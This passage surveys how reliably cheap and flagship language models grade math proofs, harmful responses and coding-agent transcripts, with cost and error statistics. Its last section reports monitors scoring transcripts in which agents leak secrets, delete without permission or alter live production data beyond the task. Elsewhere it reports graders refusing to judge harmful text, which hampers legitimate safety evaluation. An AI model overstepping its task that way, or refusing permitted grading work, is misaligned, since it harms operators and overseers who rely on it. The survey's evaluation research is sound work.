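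The pass-or-fail results of Mahdavi and colleagues are mixed. On ProofBench, a rubric raised Qwen3-30B's F1 from 55 to 71 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 76 to 80, reducing the gap between them from 21 points to 9. On a second set of 204 proofs, few of which were correct, Qwen3-30B gained only 2 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 2.

The rubric also made grading cheaper. On ProofBench, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 12,700 tokens per verdict without the rubric and 6,700 with it. Output tokens usually cost five times as much as input tokens, so saving 6,000 of them covers the cost of about 30,000 input tokens, far more than a typical rubric would need.

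Even a strong grader with a reference can pass bad proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs that GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker model, wrote for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven, so a benchmark would have reported a score of 15% instead of zero. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five verdicts fixed the grading errors.

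### Grayzel's test of cheap graders

Grayzel tested whether a cheap grader with a reference solution can replace a flagship model. Three cheap open-weight models and two flagships each graded the same 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. For each proof, they received the problem, a reference solution, the candidate proof and general grading instructions, but no marking scheme. A proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. The table reports agreement and kappa on this pass-or-fail decision.

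| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation | Cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.71 |
| Majority vote of these three | 0.855 | 0.67 | 0.65 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.68 | 0.72 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | 0.840 | 0.66 | 0.71 | $7.07 |
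| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 0.840 | 0.65 | 0.70 | $28.61 |

GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement and cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. Its two-point lead is only four proofs, too few to show that it is better.

An ordinary significance test would not prove the two equally good either, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Grayzel used a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the cheap grader is less than five points worse than the flagship, or ten proofs out of 200. A grader passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from the flagship lies above −5 points. GPT-OSS-120B passed against Opus, with an interval from −2 to +6 points. DeepSeek and the majority vote also passed against both flagships, but Gemma failed, with an interval from −9.5 to −3 points against Opus.

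The table shows the best of GPT-OSS-120B's four runs, so its result is weaker than the table suggests. Its average agreement was 0.851, slightly below Opus. If we use that average and account for the 200 proofs coming from only 30 problems, the interval for its difference from Opus runs from −4.3 to +3.4 points. This still passes, but GPT-OSS-120B could be four points worse than Opus. The flagships ran only once at each setting, so we don't know how much their results vary between runs.

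On the sample, the flagships' scores followed the humans' ranking of the proofs more closely, which matters if a benchmark measures degrees of quality. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the cheap graders' rank correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74 on all 1,000 proofs, about the same as the flagships' on the sample. Grayzel didn't run the flagships on the full set.

### Majority and unanimous votes

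On the full set, DeepSeek overtook GPT-OSS-120B, so 200 proofs were too few to identify the best cheap grader. Grayzel also compared majority voting, in which a proof passes if at least two of the three cheap models pass it, with unanimous voting, in which all three must pass it. The last column, calculated from the published precision and recall, shows the pass rate that each grader or voting rule would produce. The human graders passed 34.1% of the proofs.

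| Grader or rule | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.873 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 34.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.889 | 42.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.801 | 0.640 | 0.953 | 50.8% |
| Majority vote | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.912 | 41.8% |
| Unanimous vote | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 31.0% |

The majority vote passed 107 proofs that the humans had failed, and the unanimous vote passed 45 such proofs. But the unanimous vote failed 76 proofs that the humans had passed, compared with 30 for the majority vote. The unanimous vote is therefore better when a false pass does more harm than a false fail. The two rules' rates of agreement with the humans differ by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, but their reported pass rates differ by almost 11.

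Many of the false passes may have occurred because the graders couldn't give a score of 4 or 5. Of the unanimous vote's 45 false passes, 32 had one of those scores from a human, and the graders had to round such proofs down to a clear fail or up to a pass.

Contrary to Grayzel's prediction, unanimity did not give the highest agreement on the 600 proofs not used in any earlier analysis. It again had higher precision and lower recall than the majority vote, both on these proofs and on ProofBench. Its results also varied the least when the cheap graders regraded the 200-proof sample, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points over four runs, compared with 2.2 for GPT-OSS-120B alone.

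Gemma had the worst kappa of the three graders on IMO-GradingBench but the best on ProofBench, while DeepSeek went from best to worst. The pass rate DeepSeek reported was almost exactly right on IMO-GradingBench, where its errors canceled out, but on ProofBench it was about 17% when the true rate was 22%.

### Grading proofs without a reference

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, seem to contradict Grayzel. They gave graders only the problem and the proof, and found that cheap models trailed the flagships by about 10 points in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, averaged over three datasets and three prompts.

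Most of the gap came from flawed proofs. The small models wrongly accepted 13 percentage points more of them than the flagships did, but wrongly rejected only about 1 point more of the correct ones. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid step and called it sound. In another, it invented an argument missing from the proof, then passed the proof as if it had included that argument. A reference might prevent such errors by showing the grader what a complete argument requires, and Grayzel suggests that the reference explains why the gap disappeared.

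The two studies differ in other ways that could also explain the results:

- **Choice of models.** The 10-point gap is between the weakest cheap model and the strongest flagship. Grayzel's weakest cheap grader, Gemma, also trailed Opus, by 6 points. The claim that cheap graders keep up rests on the better two.
- **Reasoning effort.** Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest effort, and Naik and colleagues did not use high effort for small models in their main tests. In Grayzel's exploratory sample, raising the effort from minimal to the highest setting increased GPT-OSS-120B's agreement from 0.72 to 0.84, more than the whole gap between cheap models and flagships.
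- **Prompts.** One of the three prompts, which demands a strict check of every step, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points by making it reject correct proofs. Averages over the three prompts therefore depend partly on how each model reacts to that one.
- **Pass mark.** On two of the three datasets, Naik and colleagues passed only proofs with 7 points, so a proof with a small flaw and 6 points counted as wrong. Grayzel counted it as right.

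Naik and colleagues also closed most of the gap without a reference. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B a better grader. The resulting method makes 12 requests per proof, five with the same general prompt and seven with specialized ones, such as checking whether each theorem's conditions hold. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are positive. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, although the search had used only GPT-OSS-120B. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times was less accurate, and merging all the instructions into one prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt.

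On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with these 12 requests wrongly accepted 14% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 14% of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86%. Grayzel's figures imply that the same model, given one request and a reference, wrongly accepted 18% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 11% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 85%. The comparison is rough because the pass marks differ and the prompt search used some of these proofs. Still, it suggests that either a reference or several targeted checks can make a cheap grader accurate.

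The reference probably explains part of the difference between the studies, since it clearly helped the same graders in some of the tests by Ma and Mahdavi. We don't know how much it explains because Grayzel always gave the graders a reference. Running the five graders on the same 200 proofs without one would test this directly, and would cost about $40 at Grayzel's prices if Gemini stayed at default effort.

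### A simple rubric against more elaborate methods

Many tasks have no single correct answer to use as a reference, but a rubric can still tell the grader what to look for. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of using one:

- **Single rubric:** one request with the task, the scoring scale and the answer.
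- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the grader judges each required element in a separate request.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on synthetic examples.

The report tested five models on student essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), long biology answers (BioTAQ) and transcripts of agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of each benchmark's scale. The report used either the list or decomposition on each benchmark, so the two methods share a column.

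| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List or decomposition | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was the best or nearly the best on all four. Decomposition raised every model's error on HarmBench and PERSUADE. Optimization did badly on PERSUADE for four of the five models, and the report suggests that it overfitted the synthetic examples. On TwistDNA, four models had the same 18.8% error after optimization, so the new prompt may have led them to give almost every transcript the same score.

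The report's headline result, that a single rubric reduces error by 9 to 25 percentage points, measures the benefit of a better model rather than the benefit of using a rubric. The baselines were weaker graders, Prometheus on HarmBench and GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA, and they used the single rubric too.

A slightly smaller model was often good enough. With the single rubric, GPT-4.1 mini's error was within two points of GPT-4.1's on every benchmark except BioTAQ, where it was three points higher. Judging each rubric item separately helped the cheaper models on BioTAQ, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5% and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%, but it raised GPT-4.1's. With only 48 answers, all but the largest of these changes could be due to chance.

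Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise, three for each of two tasks. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference was not statistically significant. Grading 47 essays took a person about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. Even at crowdsourcing rates, a person would cost about 400 times as much. Since this was a small pilot, the cost difference is much more certain than the difference in accuracy.

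More detailed instructions also had mixed results in medicine. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of long answers to clinical questions with those of medical experts. Detailed instructions improved agreement on correctness when the scale had three points, but general instructions worked better for relevance. With suitable instructions, GPT-4o agreed with the experts on both correctness and relevance about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

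### Incomplete and wrong references

A reference can introduce its own errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a paper on grading short answers, describes how graders without a reference tend to pass wrong answers, while graders that rely only on references tend to fail correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several graders doesn't help if they all use the same incomplete reference.

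*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions with official answers, shows how grading against a reference answer can lower a score. The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It failed 10.8% of all answers that people considered correct and passed 0.9% that they considered wrong. As a result, it gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, about 10 points below the 72.0% that people gave it. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official one but less specific.

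Cheap graders seem to have particular trouble deciding whether an answer is complete. For *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people labeled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and two models did the same, given the reference answers. On a lenient measure that accepts "correct" and "incomplete", the small Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet both agreed with people about 84% of the time. On a strict measure that accepts only "correct", Llama's agreement fell to 54% and Claude's to 69%.

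A grader can be instructed to accept other valid approaches, but weaker graders may not apply such instructions well. In tests by Ma and colleagues, o3 was most accurate when it could give credit for steps missing from the marking scheme, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when they followed the scheme strictly. Strict adherence could be a disadvantage when a cheap grader evaluates a stronger model, which may be more likely to find a valid solution that the scheme's author didn't think of.

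Wrong references are worse than incomplete ones because they also reward mistakes. If 5% of the references are wrong and the grader follows them, a perfect model scores 95% and a model that makes the same mistakes as the references scores 100%. Experts can't always prevent this. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) published human judgments of whether models' answers were correct, including answers to finance questions. For one answer about the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio, one label is "incorrect" and two are "not sure". On questions like this, a reference from one person is a weak basis for grading, and having a second expert check it may improve the benchmark more than using a more expensive grader.

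## Grading safety benchmarks: harmful answers and agent transcripts

Safety benchmarks rarely come with reference answers, because a model can respond harmlessly in many ways and few benchmark makers want to write out examples of harmful answers. The grader instead has to apply a definition of harm, taken from a rubric or from its own training. Published estimates of how well graders do this range from 94% agreement with people to barely better than chance. Much of that variation comes from which responses the researchers chose to label.

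### RAND's stress tests

The Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library by Dev and colleagues at RAND, tests a grader by having a model rewrite each response and checking whether the grader gives the new version the correct verdict. A "label flip" rewrites the response so that the correct verdict changes. Other edits should not change the verdict: they add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the response, or make it longer or shorter. The harness also submits the same text several times and, for rating scales, writes new examples at each score level.

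Dev and colleagues tested four graders on HarmBench, the PERSUADE student essays, the AgentHarm agent transcripts and FORTRESS, a benchmark on misuse that threatens national security or public safety. The table shows the paper's overall cost figure and how often each grader gave the expected verdict, averaged over the tests.

| Grader | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm | Dollars per accuracy point |
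|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 78.8% | 73.9% | 52.6% | 90.6% | $0.0010 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 62.3% | 48.4% | 90.6% | $0.0196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.3% | $0.0080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.4% | 60.5% | 37.3% | 81.3% | $0.0223 |

For AgentHarm, the last row shows Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers switched models because Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it gave.

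They conclude that Llama 4 Maverick tends to be the most reliable grader at a fraction of the others' cost. It came first or tied for first on three of the four benchmarks, but the samples are tiny. Most tests used ten responses, so one response changes a test's score by 10 points. (HarmBench probably used 15, since most of its scores are multiples of one fifteenth.) On FORTRESS, Llama leads GPT-4o by 8.8 points. If all eight tests had given ten independent verdicts each, the standard error of that lead would be about 7 points. But the verdicts aren't independent, because every test edits the same ten responses. On AgentHarm, Llama and GPT-4o each graded 29 of 32 transcripts correctly, and the other two models each graded 26 correctly.

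Llama's average also obscures a poor result on the simplest test. When the harness submitted the same HarmBench items repeatedly, Llama gave the expected verdict only 38% of the time, the lowest of the four, compared with 85% for Gemini. Llama's verdicts may have varied from run to run, or they may have consistently differed from the expected ones.

The expected verdicts may be wrong. GPT-4o mini wrote the original responses for FORTRESS and HarmBench and the edits for FORTRESS, HarmBench and PERSUADE, and Gemini 3 Pro checked most of the edited texts. A human reviewer then accepted them all without changes. If an edit failed to reverse the meaning of a response, a grader that judged it correctly would lose points. On FORTRESS, the four graders averaged 50% on label flips, the worst result of the eight tests there. The scores don't show whether the graders missed half of the reversals or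 many of the reversals were unclear.

The paper also argues that changes in formatting disturb graders more than changes in wording. On HarmBench, the three formatting tests averaged 56% and the paraphrase test 72%. But on FORTRESS the results were reversed, with 78% for formatting and 58% for paraphrases.

Dollars per accuracy point is an average cost and mostly reflects price. On FORTRESS, Sonnet's figure is 14 times Llama's because its bill was about 13 times as large and its accuracy was 12% lower. The overall column is the mean of the four benchmarks' figures, although the paper describes it as total cost divided by average accuracy. The same figures imply that grading with all four models cost about $12 in total. Grading ten times as many items would have cost about $120, plus the expense of making and reviewing the edits.

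These tests give no sign that more expensive graders judge harm better. Llama is so cheap that it is the sensible choice as long as it matches the others. The tests are too small to show that it beats them, and Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

The AgentHarm results are more useful for what they show about types of error. Half of the 32 transcripts contained a violation.

| Grader | Violations missed (of 16) | False alarms (of 16) |
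|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |

Gemini and Opus have the same accuracy but would produce very different scores. If violations are rare, Gemini's false alarms would distort the scores much more than Opus's misses (see the section on grading errors). The transcripts also seem to have been short. At GPT-4o's price, the reported cost covers at most about 1,500 tokens per transcript, far fewer than a long agent run produces.

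### Responses that another grader had already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four safety classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to recognize harmful text: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the classifier published with HarmBench. People labeled 6,642 responses, and the classifiers agreed with their labels only slightly more often than chance.

The researchers gave 100 requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and with four kinds of adversarial attack. People rated each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside labelers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with the labelers on whether the response was harmful in 95% of them.

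The main test used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy varied with the attack, the evaluated model and the topic. On direct requests, for example, HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The paper gives the classifiers' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

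A different cutoff for "harmful" would not have helped much. The researchers calculated how often JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B's responses, this ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, where 50% is no better than chance.

The paper gives the total as 6,642 in the abstract and 6,442 later, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. More importantly, it describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when 1,437 is 22% of the total. Either the percentages or the class names are swapped. The paper also says that ratings become less common from 1 to 5, which suggests that the counts are right and only 22% of the responses were harmful. The paper calls the sample "relatively balanced", but the split is 78% to 22% either way.

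The difference matters because a fifth classifier, StrongREJECT, had already flagged every response in the sample as harmful. If only 22% were harmful, almost four in five of its flags were false alarms. The researchers labeled only flagged responses because most of the others were plain refusals, and labeling them would have used up the budget without revealing many errors. As a result, the sample has few easy cases, since a similar classifier had wrongly flagged every harmless response in it.

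An invented example shows how much this can lower accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a first grader flags 180 of the 1,000. The last column shows how many verdicts a second grader gets right.

| Responses | Number | Second grader is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the first grader | 90 | 54 |
| Harmless, flagged by the first grader | 90 | 45 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 10 | 0 |
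| Harmless, not flagged | 810 | 800 |

The second grader is right on 55% of the 180 flagged responses, about the same rate as the classifiers in the study, and on 90% of all 1,000. It would report a harm rate of 10.9%, close to the true 10%, although half of the responses it flags are harmless.

So the study doesn't show that these classifiers misjudge half of all responses. But its sample resembles the cases that decide an attack success rate, because evaluators often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many responses to the same request. One attack in the study collects up to 10,000 responses per request. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 1,000 responses, and is almost certain to raise one in 10,000.

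The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In its main example, the attack that collects the most responses has the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

That correction is only approximate. It removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the grader missed, which nobody labeled. For single responses, multiplying the reported rate by precision gives the share that are both harmful and flagged, and getting the true rate would also require dividing by sensitivity. When several responses to one request are flagged, the correction can also be too severe, since one harmful response is enough for the attack to succeed. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, five flagged responses would include at least one harmful one 71% of the time. The researchers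 recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Part of the disagreement may also come from differing definitions. The labelers judged whether the model was willing to help, even if its instructions would not have worked, so a classifier that looks for usable content could lose points for applying a different standard. The study tested no general-purpose model as a grader, so its results don't apply to the chat models, cheap or expensive, that many benchmarks use for grading.

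### Small samples with high agreement

Validations on more ordinary samples look far better. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to grade the models that they had trained to be safer. Two of them labeled 200 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and settled any differences between themselves. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 186 responses, or 93%. The paper's totals and error counts give the full table:

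| | Grader: unsafe | Grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: unsafe | 99 | 13 | 112 |
| People: safe | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The grader flagged 99 of 112 harmful cases (88% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged one of 88 harmless cases (99% specificity). Thirteen of its 14 errors were missed harms, so harm rates from this grader tend to be too low.

They may be lower than the 88% suggests, because the researchers chose 100 responses that the grader had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. Such a sample shows directly that 99% of the flagged responses were unsafe, and so were 13% of the unflagged ones. Sensitivity depends on how many responses the grader flags in actual use. If it flags a share f, then

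sensitivity = 0.99f / [0.99f + 0.13(1 − f)]

| Share flagged | Estimated true rate of harm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 88% |
| 20% | 30% | 66% |
| 5% | 17% | 29% |

On these benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 20% of responses after standard safety training and about 5% after the new method. The last row is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that 13% of unflagged responses are harmful even for the safest model, while the sample mixed responses from safe and unsafe models. But 13 errors are too few to tell whether the true rate for the safest model is nearer 5% or 17%.

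Kumar and colleagues argue that the harmful responses the grader missed make their method's advantage look smaller than it is. That is true if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both training methods. A reported drop in harmful responses from 20% to 5% would then be a true drop of about 17 points. But if 13% of unflagged responses are harmful under both methods, the true drop is about 13 points, less than the reported 15. A separate calibration set for each method would settle the question.

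On the same 200 responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the labels 93% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 91%, Llama Guard 2 84.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable of the four, only 82%. The difference of four responses between GPT-4o-mini and Haiku could easily be chance. The difference of 22 between GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet is too large for that, so a stronger model was less accurate on this task.

Other small checks give similar figures. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a Claude grader had a kappa of 0.86 with one annotator on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. The same study tried a program that looks for fixed phrases, which labeled less than 1% of the responses unsafe and missed most of the harm. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the majority vote of three open-weight graders with human judgments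 on 100 responses judged harmful and 100 judged harmless in each language it studied. The vote matched the human judgments on about 94% of the responses.

Agreement with human labels falls when researchers look for difficult cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) labeled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automated graders had disagreed. It classed only 132 as clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o was right 103 times (78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (77%). The other 108 had no clear answer for a yes-or-no grader to match.

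These figures are consistent with the near-chance results for flagged responses. A well-behaved model plainly refuses most direct requests for harmful content, so a cheap grader that recognizes refusals will agree with people most of the time. Adversarial attacks produce more partial compliance, odd text and responses that sound harmful but contain nothing useful. High agreement on direct requests is therefore weak evidence that a grader will agree with people on adversarial attacks.

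### Small specialized classifiers

Classifiers such as Llama Guard are attractive because they are small, return a short label and can run on one's own hardware. They also tend to make different errors from general-purpose models. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds on 1,132 model responses to questions about videos. At least three people labeled each response. The first three columns of figures below come from that paper. The last two apply the bias formula from the section on grading errors to two possible true rates of harm.

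| Grader | Agreement | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Reported if truth is 2% | Reported if truth is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 77.1% | 2.7% | 43.0% | 4% | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.5% | 12.2% | 28.6% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 21% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 20% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with an adjusted cutoff | 91.0% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 14% | 61% |

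The general-purpose models clearly do better on agreement. But the HarmBench classifier raises few false alarms, so it would give by far the most accurate score for a model that is rarely harmful. If the model is often harmful, the classifier would miss so many harmful responses that the score would fall from 60% to 35%. These projections assume that the error rates stay the same, but a safe model's refusals would probably cause fewer false alarms than the harmless responses in this sample did.

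The last row shows a way to improve a grader without paying for more text. Liu and colleagues had Qwen rate harm from 1 to 5, then averaged the five numbers, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each, instead of using the number it chose. If Qwen puts 60% on 2 and 40% on 3, the score is 2.4. They then chose the cutoff that best matched the human labels, testing it each time on labels they hadn't used to set it. This cut false alarms by a third but raised missed harms by about one percentage point. The method requires access to these probabilities, which open-weight models provide.

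Specialized classifiers do much worse on kinds of harm they weren't trained to detect. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, tested five specialized models and 37 general-purpose ones on 534 examples. Every specialized model did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar or smaller size. Google's ShieldGemma performed close to chance. IBM's Granite Guardian, however, beat Qwen in four of the six categories it was designed for. Llama Guard 3 did badly on responses that could damage a company's reputation, which few people would expect a safety classifier to look for.

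The best general-purpose grader, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96, and several open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well. Longer prompts with worked reasoning helped most of the large models but few of the small ones. One person labeled all 534 examples, and only 34 of them involved successful or failed attacks, so the study provides little evidence about the hard cases above.

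Combining several classifiers doesn't remove these gaps. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if at least two of three classifiers flag it. One of them, ShieldGemma, checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material. It isn't designed to flag a response that violates privacy but contains none of these, so both other classifiers must flag that response for it to count as unsafe. If each catches 70% of such cases and their errors are independent, the vote catches only 49%.

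### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

A cheap grader can be consistent and still apply a different standard from the benchmark's makers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six mostly low-priced models as judges of GPT-4o-mini's responses. Some of the requests involved violence, crime or other obvious harm, and the others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people.

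The graders mostly agreed about obvious harm. On regulated advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most responses unsafe, giving the reason that a language model shouldn't offer such advice at all, while the other five graders rated most of them safe. If the benchmark doesn't specify which standard to use, neither rating is a mistake. A one-line rule in the rubric might resolve this disagreement better than a larger model would.

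Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each grader kept its verdict. They report raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. On regulated advice, Command A's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It called almost everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched nearly as often by chance. Haiku had the lowest raw agreement, 80%, and the highest alpha, 0.58. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, so they could measure the graders' consistency but not their accuracy.

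### Refusals, content filters and suspended accounts

Vendors' safeguards can disrupt grading with a hosted model. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked too many of their requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes proprietary models, partly because vendors often suspended the researchers' accounts when they submitted harmful text for grading. A suspension halfway through a benchmark can be a bigger problem than the price of grading, since the remaining items may need a different grader with different error rates.

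Running an open-weight model avoids the filter and the account, but the model may still refuse to grade. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes declined to judge harmful text, as did GPT-4o and Gemini. Refusals were most common with the shortest prompt, so more detailed instructions may prevent some of them.

The same problem affects the testing of graders. In RAND's harness, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes raised a safety error when checking an edited response, and GPT-4o-mini took over. GPT-4o's safeguards also interfered when it was adding violations to AgentHarm transcripts. A person had to correct 14 of those 16 transcripts, compared with two of the 16 in which the model removed violations.

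A grader's refusals bias the score if they are more common for harmful responses. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful and 900 harmless responses, and the grader refuses to judge 30 of the harmful ones and 9 of the harmless ones but judges the rest correctly. The true harm rate is 10%, but excluding the refusals gives 70 out of 961, or about 7.3%.

| Treatment of refusals | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|
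| Leave them out | 7.3% |
| Count them as harmless | 7.0% |
| Count them as harmful | 10.9% |

Leaving out unreadable grades, as Inspect does by default, can therefore hide a substantial part of the harm. It can also distort comparisons between models, because the model that gives the most explicit instructions may trigger the most refusals from the grader and look safer than it is. Counting refusals as harmful works better in this example, but it would exaggerate the harm if the grader often refused because of the wording of the request. Sending the refused items to a second grader or a person avoids guessing.

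### Severity scores for coding agents

Knowing how much damage an agent could have done is often more useful than knowing whether it broke a rule. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), the AI safety organization Apollo Research had 16 models score 2,904 coding-agent transcripts from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

Apollo started with real coding sessions and had a model insert a failure into each. The failures included revealing a password or personal data, deleting something without permission, ignoring an instruction, and creating other security problems. The grader received the whole transcript and a rubric for the relevant kind of failure, but no information about what the model had inserted or where. This is easier than open-ended monitoring, where the grader isn't told which kind of failure to look for.

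Claude Opus 4.8 with high reasoning effort had the highest rank correlation with the reference scores, 0.90, and cost $0.42 per transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning reached 0.89 at $0.19 per transcript. Sonnet's average error was 0.96 points, compared with about 0.88 for Opus. Grading all 2,904 transcripts would cost about $550 with Sonnet and $1,220 with Opus. Apollo Research's choice for a small budget, Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning, cost $0.04 per transcript, or about $116 for the whole set.

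Reasoning mainly helped the small graders, raising their rank correlations by 0.06 to 0.09 from starting points such as 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini. The gain was 0.012 for Opus 4.8 and too small to distinguish from zero for most other large models. For GPT-5.5, reasoning added $0.10 per transcript and reduced the average error by 0.05 points, but didn't measurably improve the ranking. Apollo suggests that the large models had little left to gain from reasoning because the required output format already made every grader write a structured justification. The length of the justifications was almost unrelated to accuracy.

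Averages like these hide large disagreements about individual transcripts. In one, an agent that should only have fixed a bug and written tests also ran a program that changed live production data. In another, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Grader | Changed production data | Saved a public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
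| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If a score of 7 triggered human review, GPT-5.5 would send both transcripts for review and the Claude models would send neither. The Claude models often identified a violation but discounted it because the work was internal or the damage was reversible. This resembles the AgentHarm result, where Opus 4.5 missed more violations than the other graders. A cutoff chosen for one grader therefore needs to be checked before it is used with another, even when the two rank transcripts almost equally well.

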